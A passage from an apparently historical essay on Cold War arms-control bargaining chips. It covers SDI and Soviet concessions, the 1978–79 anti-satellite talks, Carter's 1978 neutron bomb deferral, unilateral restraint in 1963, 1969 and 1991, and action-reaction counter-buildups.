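| May 1986 | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for 15–20 years, and clearer rules on research and testing |
| October 1986 | No withdrawal for 10 years, and tests of space-based parts only in laboratories |
| April 1987 | No withdrawal, and an agreed list of devices that neither side would put in space |
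| September 1989 | No new agreement on space weapons |

In April 1987 Moscow also offered to settle for strict observance of the 1972 treaty, with a joint commission to handle disputes.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to cut half the Soviet long-range arsenal in return for a limit on SDI. This was a much smaller concession than it appeared, because he wanted most of the cuts under discussion anyway, provided that the United States made them too. When he could not get the limit, he went ahead with the medium-range cuts and later with many of the others. Moscow would clearly have preferred a restricted SDI, but not enough to give up agreements that it valued for other reasons.

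### Whether SDI forced Soviet concessions

Many American supporters of SDI argue more broadly that it brought the Soviet Union back to the talks after the 1983 walkout, and then persuaded its leaders that they could not afford a technological race. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, still thinks it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

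Podvig tested this against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. He found little sign that SDI had affected Soviet planning before the talks resumed. The commission that supervised the arms industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American program. Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically take SDI into account until about 1985. Moscow insisted in 1984 on discussing space weapons, but it had not improved its offers on missiles since 1983. One would expect better offers if limiting SDI had been its main aim.

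Podvig also found no evidence that the response to SDI added substantially to the Soviet military burden. Many of the projects that the defence industry presented as a response were older than SDI, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. Soviet officials gave little attention to moving money from defence to civilian needs until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. By then they were confident that relatively cheap countermeasures would work. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had ordered faster work on these countermeasures, but the plans reached the Soviet Defence Council only in July 1987. The plans therefore explain Moscow's retreat on SDI later that year better than they explain the decision in February.

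Podvig also finds no sign that Moscow considered "trading" its long-range forces for limits on SDI. This seems hard to reconcile with Reykjavik, where Moscow offered exactly that trade. He argues that Moscow's goal was the cuts themselves, and that limits on SDI were a condition for making them safely. If so, SDI delayed the cuts, because Moscow was prepared to wait until Washington changed its position. The later agreements support him, since Moscow accepted large reductions without needing a concession on SDI once it worried less about American defences.

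One official's papers do not show what every Soviet leader thought. Podvig himself reports that SDI caused serious concern, partly because the political leadership struggled to resist its own defence industry's demands for a matching program. He thinks SDI mainly strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to continue the arms race. His evidence does not rule out the possibility that Gorbachev became more eager for an agreement because he wanted to defeat those officials.

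Cameron's account gives less support to the idea that arms control was a cooperative search for safety. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability". In the traditional sense, which Schelling and Morton Halperin developed in 1961, this meant that neither side could gain much by striking first, because the other could always retaliate. Missile defences threatened this stability because a country that struck first might then be able to block its weakened opponent's retaliation. The Soviet Union argued that both SDI and accurate new American missiles undermined stability in this sense. The Reagan administration argued that defences would create a better kind of stability, and that the most dangerous weapons were the heavy Soviet ICBMs. It said much less about the growing ability of its own submarine and cruise missiles to destroy Soviet silos.

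The American version prevailed. Of the five main disputes that Cameron follows, the United States won three, on space weapons, heavy ICBMs and air-launched cruise missiles, and got most of what it wanted on sea-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union won only the right to keep mobile ICBMs. One Soviet analysis estimated that START I's generous rules for counting bomber weapons would allow the United States to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380, although the treaty's nominal limit was 6,000 each.

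Gorbachev knew that these were large concessions, and he complained that the American ones were "just sunflower seeds" by comparison. Cameron attributes the Soviet concessions mainly to causes other than SDI. Gorbachev thought that small advantages meant little while both countries could still destroy each other. He hoped that his concessions would encourage American ones, and he needed to reduce military spending. By the summer of 1991 he also wanted Western financial aid.

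Washington therefore kept SDI and still got the cuts it wanted. Reagan's refusal at Reykjavik looks shrewd in hindsight, but he could not have known in 1986 how weak the Soviet Union would become. The delay also mattered, because under the Reykjavik texts both sides would have halved their long-range forces by the end of 1991. Instead, they signed START I only in July of that year and then had to start carrying it out.

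When it signed START I, the Soviet Union declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START I. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a national missile defence with interceptors in space. China and Russia had jointly condemned the project as destabilizing earlier that month. That September, President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year, but warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the offer.

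## Unequal starting positions: the anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

Reagan refused to trade a research program that Moscow feared. President Carter started from a weaker position when he opened talks on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons in 1978. The Soviet Union already had a working interceptor and the United States had only a development program, so an agreement that froze both sides where they stood would have favoured the Soviet Union.

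### The two weapons

The Soviet Union first tested its interceptor against a target in orbit in October 1968. A rocket adapted from the SS-9 missile put the interceptor into the same orbital plane as its target. The interceptor caught up after one or two orbits and exploded nearby, scattering pellets. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, a case study that runs to the end of 1983, counts 20 tests: seven by December 1971, nine between February 1976 and May 1978, and four after April 1980. The US Air Force called a test successful if the interceptor came within five miles of its target. By that standard, about 70 per cent of the two-orbit attacks worked but only 40 per cent of the faster one-orbit attacks, and a new heat-seeking sensor failed every time.

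The interceptor was also slow to use. A satellite's orbit stays in roughly the same plane while the Earth turns beneath it, so the Soviet launch site passed through that plane only twice a day. The satellite was usually too far away at those times, and a good opportunity came only once every several days. The interceptor had never hit a target above 1,000 kilometres, while the main American communications and early-warning satellites orbited at 36,000 kilometres. General Allen told senators that the system had "a very questionable operational capability for a few launches".

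The tests matched the orbits of Chinese satellites more closely than those of American ones, and several came soon after Chinese launches. Moscow may therefore have built the interceptor partly with China in mind.

The United States had kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands until the mid-1970s, but their explosions would have damaged its own satellites. It planned to replace them with a missile launched from an F-15 fighter. The missile would fly straight up and release a small homing device to ram the target. Because the aircraft could move to a place the satellite was about to pass over, the missile did not have to match the satellite's orbit. Specialists advising the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, judged the American weapon clearly superior to the Soviet one at a workshop recorded in *Arms Control in Space* (1984). They thought neither was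 a severe military threat, because neither could reach high orbits.

### Why Washington wanted the weapon

President Ford ordered a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, days before he left office. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 345* shows that he wanted to be able to disable six to ten important Soviet satellites within a week. He ordered a separate program to disrupt satellites electronically and kept its existence secret. He told officials to look for arms control measures that would complement the weapon, but not to let the search delay it.

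Ford's advisers wanted the weapon mainly because they were worried about Soviet satellites that found American warships and passed their positions to ships and submarines carrying long-range missiles, as Smith reported in late 1976 in *Memorandum From the Deputy Chief of the Office of Assistant Director (Smith)*. They considered having a counterpart to the Soviet interceptor "a fortuitous benefit" and doubted that it would deter Moscow from attacking American satellites in a war.

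This made a trade harder. If both countries gave up their weapons, American satellites would be safer, but so would the Soviet satellites that were tracking the US Navy. But some intelligence officials feared that an American weapon would provoke Moscow into interfering with US reconnaissance satellites, and they doubted that the weapon was worth that risk.

Carter proposed limits to Moscow in March 1977, and the Pentagon announced the same month that it was speeding up its military space programs. Carter at first restricted testing in space, but early in 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, proposed lifting the restriction. Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed, writing that the United States could not be confident of an interceptor it had not tested against targets in space. He wanted to keep open the option of flight tests by 1981 and needed congressional support for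 the money. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski also gave a bargaining reason. He and Brown thought that showing a firm intention to build a good weapon quickly would help by "enhancing the likelihood of Soviet acceptance of U.S. proposals". Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted any test to require a further presidential decision. Brzezinski suggested keeping such a limit as a private understanding with Brown, so that it would not weaken the positive statement on testing, and Carter agreed.

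### What to ban

Officials in Washington disagreed about what a treaty should prohibit. A ban on using anti-satellite weapons would have let both sides keep building them. It might have discouraged an attack in peacetime, but few people expected it to survive a major war.

A ban on possession would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle its interceptors, and the United States could not have confirmed that none remained. Brown raised this concern with Congress. Yet the Pentagon favoured allowing both sides to develop and deploy anti-satellite weapons, which would have let Moscow keep its interceptors openly. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* points out this contradiction.

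Tests were much easier to observe, because they took place in orbit. The specialists at the 1984 workshop agreed that a country could hide some partial tests among ordinary space flights, but not enough of them to trust a sophisticated new weapon. However, by the summer of 1978 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests, while the United States had not yet tested its new missile. In the MIRV talks of 1970, the positions had been reversed. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report on these weapons, a short test ban would have held back Soviet testing while the Americans worked on the ground, but an indefinite one might have made the Soviet lead permanent.

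Carter's senior advisers had seen the difficulty before the talks began. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that they accepted a ban on tests in space as a basis for later negotiations. They also ordered a study of whether to accept the Soviet lead or let both sides keep testing until they were more equal. Their draft prohibited space tests of anti-satellite systems but allowed space tests of electronic systems for disrupting satellites. Carter wrote in the margin that this "seems in conflict".

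### Helsinki, Bern and Vienna

The first round took place in Helsinki from 8 to 16 June 1978. According to the CIA's *ASAT Arms Control Paper*, the Soviet delegation seemed open to an agreement not to interfere with satellites but would not discuss a comprehensive ban or a ban on testing in space. The delegation apparently never acknowledged that the Soviet Union had an interceptor. The Pentagon opposed a test ban, so the American side did not press hard for one.

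The second round ran in Bern from 23 January to 16 February 1979. Afterwards, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance (1979) proposed insisting on a suspension of tests and aiming for an agreement in time for Carter's summit with Brezhnev in June.

The delegations met again in Vienna on 23 April and exchanged draft texts on 16 May. The United States proposed that neither side test until January 1981. Vance told Ambassador Dobrynin on 17 May that he welcomed the Soviet response to the proposal, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* reports that Moscow rejected the proposal, so the response may have been only partly favourable, or Moscow may have hardened its position later.

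The Soviet Union had reason to refuse the suspension, even though it had not tested its interceptor for a year. Brown had been planning for flight tests by 1981, so the suspension would have held the United States back little or not at all and would have ended just as its missile was ready to fly.

The Soviet delegation raised three other objections:

- **Third countries.** It did not want the agreement to protect Chinese satellites or those of America's NATO allies. China had not joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and an interceptor built partly against China would have lost much of its purpose if Chinese satellites were off limits.
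- **The space shuttle.** It argued that a spacecraft able to approach and retrieve satellites could also attack them, and wanted to restrict such flights. The Americans answered that nobody would risk a costly, vulnerable shuttle and its crew in this way, but they weakened their case by disclosing that it might inspect Soviet space weapons.
- **Hostile acts.** It wanted the right to attack a satellite that was itself being used for what it called hostile or pernicious acts.

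Vance reported progress on which satellites to cover and called hostile acts perhaps the most difficult issue left. *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to Telegram the Department of State* (Buchheim, 1979) describes a long argument on 4 May about such acts. Robert Buchheim, the chief American negotiator, wanted a simple promise not to damage, destroy or move the other side's satellites. A side that disliked what a satellite was doing could ask for consultations, propose an amendment or ultimately withdraw. His Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, replied that a country might have to respond within minutes or hours, while withdrawal would take weeks or months. Buchheim said he found it hard to take seriously a danger that could suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland with one bite".

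Buchheim's argument was stronger, because a country that could decide for itself when an act was hostile would hardly have limited itself. But Khlestov also asked what a country could do about a threatening satellite if it could not damage or move it. Buchheim told him to ask his own experts. The obvious answer was jamming. The American proposal did not restrict it, and Ford had ordered a secret jamming program. The United States was offering to give up a weapon it had not yet tested while keeping another way to disable satellites.

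### Why the talks stopped

The Vienna round ended on 15 June 1979 without an agreement. The delegations felt they had gone as far as they could without further study at home, and agreed that whichever side was ready first would tell the other. The National Reconnaissance Office's *ASAT Treaty* (1979) shows that Vance had just urged Carter to accept a treaty that included a test ban, so the administration had not yet settled its position.

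Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months later, which helps to explain why there was no fourth round of talks. The first three rounds had already failed to resolve the disputes over testing and hostile acts. The Soviet Union resumed testing in April 1980, and Carter never reopened the talks. If relations had been better, the two sides might have settled for a narrow promise not to attack satellites, since they had begun a joint text, but that promise would have left the Soviet interceptor and the American program in place.

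It is hard to say how much the American program helped. One participant in the 1984 workshop said that the Soviets "accepted it on faith" that the United States could build such a weapon, even though it had not had even "a paper program". The last part was an exaggeration, since Brown had recently asked Congress for $73 million to develop space warfare techniques, as NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* reported when the Helsinki round opened. The Soviets entered the talks before the American missile had flown, but the prospect of that missile was not enough to make them accept a test ban.

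### Better Soviet offers and an unwilling buyer

The Soviet Union's public offers improved as the American missile came closer to its first flight. In August 1981 Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons stationed in orbit, which would have allowed both the Soviet interceptor and the American missile. Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, agreed with State Department analysts that the space shuttle's first flight had probably prompted the proposal. Two years later Moscow proposed to ban all tests of anti-satellite weapons and destroy existing ones, including its own, which was much the same as what the Carter administration had wanted in 1979.

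This is what the bargaining-chip argument predicts, though Moscow also had other motives. The same treaty would have blocked the space-based missile defences Reagan wanted, and the Soviet government could expect credit abroad for an offer it knew Reagan would refuse.

Reagan's officials told Congress that they needed the American missile partly to make Moscow negotiate in good faith, but Moscow was already asking for negotiations. In March 1984 the administration reported that it had found no new agreement that would serve American interests overall. It said that verification would be difficult and that the United States needed to be able to threaten Soviet satellites that helped to target American forces. In June the Soviet Union offered talks and proposed that both sides stop testing from the day they opened. Washington agreed to talk but not to stop testing, it wanted to discuss nuclear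 missiles as well, and the meeting never took place.

### The congressional bans and the Soviet moratorium

Congress itself tried to halt anti-satellite tests. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 0 to forbid tests against objects in space unless the president certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban. The next year the House voted to ban them until the Soviet Union or another foreign power conducted one. The final law was weaker. It allowed up to three tests in fiscal 1985, after 1 March, if the president made certain certifications. Hackett objected in *Violating SALT*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that the House ban would leave the United States with an untested weapon and lock the country into inferiority.

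On 13 September 1985 an American missile destroyed the US satellite P78-1, according to The Black Vault's *Anti-Satellite Weapons*. That December Congress banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test its own weapon. Congress renewed the ban in the next two years, and the Pentagon cancelled the program in 1988 without a treaty.

The Soviet Union had last tested its interceptor in June 1982. In August 1983 it promised not to be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon into space, as long as other countries also refrained. The promise was ambiguous, because the Soviet interceptor was based on the ground and went into space only when launched. But Moscow did not resume testing, even after the American test of 1985 gave it an excuse.

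From December 1985 the two policies worked much like a trade. Each country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and each could see whether the other was testing. A Soviet test would have let the United States test its own missile, which was the better weapon. This arrangement also avoided most of the disputes that had blocked agreement in Vienna. Neither side had to define a hostile act, restrict the shuttle or count hidden interceptors, because the only condition was that neither test.

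It was still a loose bargain. The Reagan administration opposed the congressional bans, and Moscow had stopped testing before they existed, perhaps because it was satisfied with the weapon it had. Rising costs also made the American program easier to cancel. The cancellation went beyond what the bans required, and the Soviet Union kept its interceptor. The clearest American gain was that Moscow did not test a better one, which mattered because the United States relied heavily on its satellites.

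### Tests since 2007

China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007. In February 2008 the United States shot down a malfunctioning spy satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, confirming the 1984 workshop's agreed view that no treaty could remove every weapon able to hit a satellite. India held a destructive test in 2019, and Russia did so in November 2021. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. More than 30 other countries have since made that promise, but Russia, China and India have not. As of 2026 no treaty yet bans anti-satellite weapons, and the American promise does not cover jamming, lasers or interceptors that go into orbit.

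## Restraint without a return: Carter's neutron bomb deferral

The American promise in 2022 to stop destructive anti-satellite tests was an act of unilateral restraint, which means giving up or delaying a weapon without first securing a concession in return. Supporters of bargaining chips consider this a mistake because a rival will not make concessions for something it already has. Their usual example is President Carter's decision in April 1978 to put off producing the neutron bomb. He got almost nothing from Moscow in return and embarrassed his most important ally in Europe, but it is less clear that he would have got much more by bargaining.

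### A warhead for use against tanks

The neutron bomb, or enhanced radiation weapon, is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than other nuclear weapons. American physicists conceived it in 1958, according to *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015). The army wanted it for the Lance, a missile with a range of up to 78 miles, and for artillery shells. NATO expected massed Soviet tanks to lead any invasion of West Germany. Neutrons pass through armour and would kill the crews, while the smaller blast would spare more of the surrounding towns.

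On 6 June 1977 The Washington Post reported that an obscure line of the federal budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". Carter, who had been president for less than five months, admitted that he had not known about it (Carter, 1977, *The President's News Conference*). Egon Bahr, a senior figure in West Germany's governing party, called the weapon a perversion because it put the safety of property above that of people. A stronger objection was that a weapon that did less damage to West Germany would be more tempting to use, and any use might lead to an all-out nuclear war. Supporters argued that if NATO could use the weapon without destroying the country it was defending, Moscow would be more likely to believe that NATO would use it, and so less likely to attack.

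The Soviet government campaigned hard against the weapon. A September 1977 CIA study, quoted in InsideHook's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, described an operation that used every kind of printed and electronic media and various front organizations. Carter nevertheless persuaded Congress to keep the production money available while he made up his mind.

### The plan to trade it

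Carter's senior advisers met on 16 November 1977 to discuss what they could ask for in return. One possibility was a reduction in Soviet tanks, through the talks on conventional forces in Europe. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the American ambassador to those talks, Stanley Resor, both favoured this. The other possibility was a limit on the SS-20 missile. Resor expected Moscow to reject that immediately, because the SS-20 was far more powerful than the neutron bomb and had a far longer range.

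The advisers also disagreed about how much the neutron bomb was worth to the United States. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it was militarily "not that important", which should have made it easy to trade. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered it essential to modernizing NATO's short-range nuclear forces and did not want to exchange it for tanks. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, thought it hardly mattered whether they offered to trade it for tanks or for the SS-20 missile, because either offer would be a "political gesture" to counter the Soviet campaign. Carter decided to offer the trade for the SS-20.

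By early 1978 the plan had three steps. Carter would announce that the United States was going to produce the weapon. He would then offer not to deploy it if the Soviet Union showed restraint in return. If Moscow refused, the allies would accept the weapon on their territory.

The plan was meant to get around the fact that neither Washington nor Bonn wanted to go first. Carter did not want to take the blame for producing an unpopular weapon that the Europeans might then refuse. A West German official told The Washington Post in September 1977 that his government would not "make political fools of ourselves" by inviting deployment before Carter had decided on production. Schmidt also insisted that at least one other country on the European mainland take the weapon, so Britain's willingness to do so did not satisfy him.

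### Carter changes his mind

The allies were due to endorse the plan at a NATO meeting on 20 March 1978, but Carter had it postponed at the last moment. He wrote in his diary that month that he wanted to cancel the weapon without looking weak to the Europeans, "who don't want it anyhow". Brzezinski, his national security adviser, urged him on 24 March not to give up the weapon without a tangible concession and not to blame the allies in public.

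Viola argues that European reluctance does not explain the decision and that Carter had stopped believing the weapon was militarily useful, because he feared that using it would lead to a wider nuclear war. This is hard to reconcile with a note Viola also prints, which shows that in August 1978 Carter told Brzezinski he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it. Carter probably thought it was worth having only if the allies shared the political burden.

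Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, gave Schmidt the news in Hamburg on 31 March. The State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records that Schmidt took it fairly calmly but could not hide his astonishment. He had worked to persuade other Germans and other governments to support the three steps, including deployment in West Germany, and had welcomed the idea of using the weapon as a bargaining chip against the SS-20 or, preferably, Soviet tanks. When Christopher asked whether giving it up might still improve Soviet behaviour generally, Schmidt asked what the Americans had got for the B-1, the bomber Carter had cancelled the previous June.

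Carter settled on a deferral, which Brzezinski had proposed as a compromise. Announcing it on 7 April, Carter (1978) said in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* that Soviet restraint in "conventional and nuclear arms programs and force deployments" would influence the final decision. He did not mention the SS-20 or tanks, set a deadline or say how much restraint would be enough. He also told the Pentagon to modernize the Lance warhead and the 8-inch artillery weapon so that it could add the radiation components later.

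Schmidt had spent much of his political capital persuading his own party to support deployment, according to ADST. He told parliament that Bonn had informed Washington six months earlier that it was ready to take the weapon, but he defended the deferral as a signal to the Warsaw Pact, according to the Press' *Support for Carter* (1978). He won the vote by fifteen, more than his normal majority, as he told Carter in a telephone conversation published by the Office of the Historian. The immediate damage at home was therefore limited, but the damage to the alliance lasted longer. Harold Brown concluded that the affair had shaken Europeans' confidence that America was willing to defend them, and Aaron later said that without it Washington would have felt less need to answer the SS-20 with new missiles.

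### The Soviet reply and Reagan's order

In January 1978, before the deferral, Brezhnev wrote to Carter proposing that both countries renounce production of neutron weapons, and warned that the Soviet Union would otherwise respond as it had to the atomic bomb. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978) contains the letter. Brezhnev later complained in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* that Carter's answer was not constructive.

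Moscow first responded publicly to the deferral by calling it "mere tactics", NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow* reported. Later in April, Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union would not build the neutron bomb if the United States did not. The *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978* (1978) records him telling the Politburo that he had given Secretary of State Vance advance notice of the Soviet steps in response to the deferral. Moscow therefore felt it should respond, but its pledge did little more than repeat the January proposal. Carter (1978), in *The President's News Conference*, said the pledge had "no significance at all", because the weapon was meant to stop large tank forces and NATO had none.

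In October the United States announced that it would start producing components for neutron warheads. The Press article *Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow* (1978) reports that Izvestia accused Carter of introducing the weapon piece by piece. The accusation was largely fair, because Carter had put off only the final assembly. In March 1980 he told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss that the United States was still building the neutron bomb.

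In August 1981, President Reagan ordered the assembly of neutron weapons. Defense Secretary Weinberger said the United States could send the finished weapons overseas within hours, according to EBSCO's *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs*. Reagan stored them in the United States, so he did not have to ask any ally to accept them. He also did not offer to trade them.

### Whether Moscow would have paid

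Moscow clearly wanted to stop the neutron bomb, but it could try to do so without giving up SS-20s. Its campaign targeted an undecided president and allied governments that feared their voters. Soviet officials could reasonably hope that the weapon would never reach Europe, even if they offered nothing in return.

Later events suggest that Resor was right about the SS-20. When NATO threatened in 1983 to deploy missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, Moscow still insisted on keeping at least 120 SS-20s in Europe. It would hardly have conceded more to stop a battlefield weapon with a range of 78 miles. A reduction in tanks was a more plausible exchange, since tanks and neutron bombs mattered to the same battle. But the conventional force talks ended in 1989 without a treaty, after more than fifteen years. Carter probably lost, at most, a small Soviet concession.

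The deferral hurt Carter more with the allies, mainly because of how he reached it. Brzezinski had advised him in 1977 that the Europeans would accept the weapon if pressed but, for political reasons, would be happy to see it cancelled. If Carter had rejected it that summer, Schmidt would not yet have had to defend it. By March 1978, Schmidt had committed himself to a plan that Carter then abandoned. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense*, which supported the weapon and was written a month after the deferral, also criticized Carter's erratic handling of it.

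Some of the damage would have occurred anyway. That October, The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* reported that NATO's commanders all thought they needed neutron warheads to stop a tank attack. Schmidt was already worried that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in Europe. An orderly cancellation would have disappointed them too, but would not have made them doubt that Carter would keep to an agreed plan.

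### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood believed that a government could get a response to unilateral restraint if it planned the restraint carefully. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes his proposal, in which the United States would begin with a conciliatory step small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the Soviet Union that something had changed. Washington would take a bigger step if Moscow responded with a comparable one, and could return to its earlier policy if Moscow did nothing. Osgood wanted governments to announce each step in advance, invite but not require a response, and carry out the step on schedule.

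In October 1961 Osgood told a disarmament group at Harvard that the arms race gave grounds for hope because it showed that each power responded to the other's actions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). But a country has less reason to respond to restraint than to new missiles, since ignoring a rival's missiles may put it in danger, while it loses nothing by ignoring a rival's restraint and may even gain. Osgood's remedy was to make the later, larger steps depend on a response to the first, so that a rival that merely accepted the first step would miss the rest.

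Carter's deferral was reversible, but it differed in most other ways from the steps Osgood had in mind. Carter did not describe a larger step he would take in return for Soviet restraint. His request was so broad that Moscow could not have known when it had done enough. Washington was making the weapon's components within about six months. Moscow also had no obvious matching step to take, since it had little use for a neutron bomb of its own.

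### First steps in 1963, 1969 and 1991

President Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union could respond by not testing, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. In August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The Belfer Center credits Kennedy's pause with leading directly to the treaty. That may overstate its effect, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Both powers had also just finished large series of tests, so neither gave up much by pausing. The pause probably helped to complete an agreement that both already wanted.

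On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. His advisers saw little military use for them because the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones, and the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. After signing, however, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

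The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and biological weapons are easy to hide in ordinary laboratories. The Soviet government could have broken the treaty just as easily if Nixon had kept the American weapons until Moscow signed, so it would be wrong to blame the Soviet violation on his decision to act first.

The largest unilateral step came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Koch (2012) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that by the end of 28 September, no American bombers were on alert for the first time in over 30 years. Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals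 on 5 October. In a later paper with the same title, Koch (2018), who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, calls the American measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States acted without waiting for Moscow but challenged it to take comparable steps.

The two governments did in eight days what a treaty might have taken years to arrange. Moscow responded partly because it also wanted to gather up weapons scattered across republics on the verge of independence. But neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and Russia still has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

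Bush consulted the allies less than Carter had. According to Koch, their leaders learned of the plan only hours before he announced it. This did not cause a quarrel like the one in 1978, because Bush had not asked the allies to defend the weapons he was giving up, and many West Germans had wanted them gone for years. The weapons included Lance warheads and nuclear artillery shells, so the United States finally gave up its neutron bombs in an exchange it had not negotiated.

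## Counter-buildups: when a bargaining chip makes the rival build

When Carter deferred the neutron bomb, Moscow hardly responded. A government that builds a weapon as a bargaining chip runs the opposite risk, that the rival will respond by building too. This risk is the concern of the fourth condition, that the rival has no easier response than making a concession.

In the three-number model, a countermeasure matters only because of what it costs the rival. But many countermeasures to nuclear weapons also make the weapon's owner less safe. Suppose again that the weapon is worth 20 to its owner and that the rival can protect itself for 35. If the talks fail and the rival builds a countermeasure that reduces the owner's security by 30, the owner ends up 10 worse off than if neither side had built anything.

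### The action-reaction thesis

The action-reaction thesis holds that one side's weapons program causes the other to start or enlarge its own. Its best-known statement is in Defense Secretary McNamara's speech of 18 September 1967, which announced the Sentinel missile defence. McNamara said that each side's nuclear programs, and even programs it might realistically start, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He warned that a heavy missile defence of the whole United States would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled the advantage (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

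Caution and long lead times drive counter-buildups. Nuclear weapons take years to build, so each side has to prepare for the forces its rival might have by the time new weapons are ready. McNamara argued in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". By his figures, 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, but American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and a cautious Soviet planner had to prepare for all of them.

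In 1969, the MIT scientist George Rathjens warned in Scientific American's *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* that new weapons programs might only leave both countries less secure. He thought the two sides could break the cycle of buildups by reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions and capabilities. A bargaining chip makes this difficult, because its owner has to convince the rival that the weapon is coming. According to Arms Control Wonk, Paul Warnke, who became Carter's chief SALT negotiator, thought that building unnecessary weapons for "bargaining strength" would only bring a comparable Soviet response.

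A rival can respond by copying the weapon, which restores the balance but leaves both sides facing more of the weapons they feared. It can also look for a cheap counter, such as decoys to confuse a missile defence, or start a program of its own, partly to have something to trade for the original weapon.

### Hayes's argument about equality

Hayes argued in 1974 that American policy practically forced the Soviet Union to acquire bargaining chips of its own. The United States insisted that any agreement leave the two sides roughly equal, and it brought new programs to the talks to trade away. He thought that either policy could work alone but that together they would prevent reductions and probably start a new round of competition.

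Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and neither will sign a treaty that leaves it with fewer than the other. The first starts a program for 200 new warheads and offers to cancel it if the second retires 200 old ones. The second refuses, because it would have 800 warheads to the first country's 1,000. Instead it starts its own program for 200, so that it can offer to cancel that program in return. By the time they agree, half of each program has too many supporters to cancel. The treaty cancels the other half, so each country adds 100 warheads, and the process begins again.

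| Round | Warheads each side has at the start | New warheads each side plans | Warheads each side cancels | Warheads each side has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 200 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 200 | 100 | 1,300 |

After three treaties, each country has 30 per cent more warheads than it started with, although the negotiators can truthfully say they stopped another 300 on each side. If they had cancelled every new program in full, both countries would still have 1,000. Hayes saw the 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty as a similarly empty trade, because each government gave up a second site it had no plans to build.

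The example assumes that neither country would have started its program without the talks. If both wanted 200 more warheads in each round anyway, the treaties halved the buildup. The argument also depends on the two sides starting out equal. A country that starts behind can trade a new program for cuts in its rival's larger force, and both can finish at the same level. Two equal countries could also each retire 200 old warheads. Hayes accepted that equality alone did not prevent this, but he thought that negotiators busy cancelling each other's new programs would feel no pressure to try it.

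### Telling a reaction from an existing plan

Two rivals that build at the same time may be reacting to each other, or each may be following its own plan. Start dates help distinguish the two. A weapon already in development before the rival's buildup began cannot have started as a response, although its owner may have sped it up or ordered more. A reaction should also change something that outsiders or later historians can see, such as the planned number of weapons or where they are based. A device that is useful only against one threat is better evidence of a reaction than a general-purpose missile is, and the evidence is stronger still if the rival drops the program once the threat has gone.

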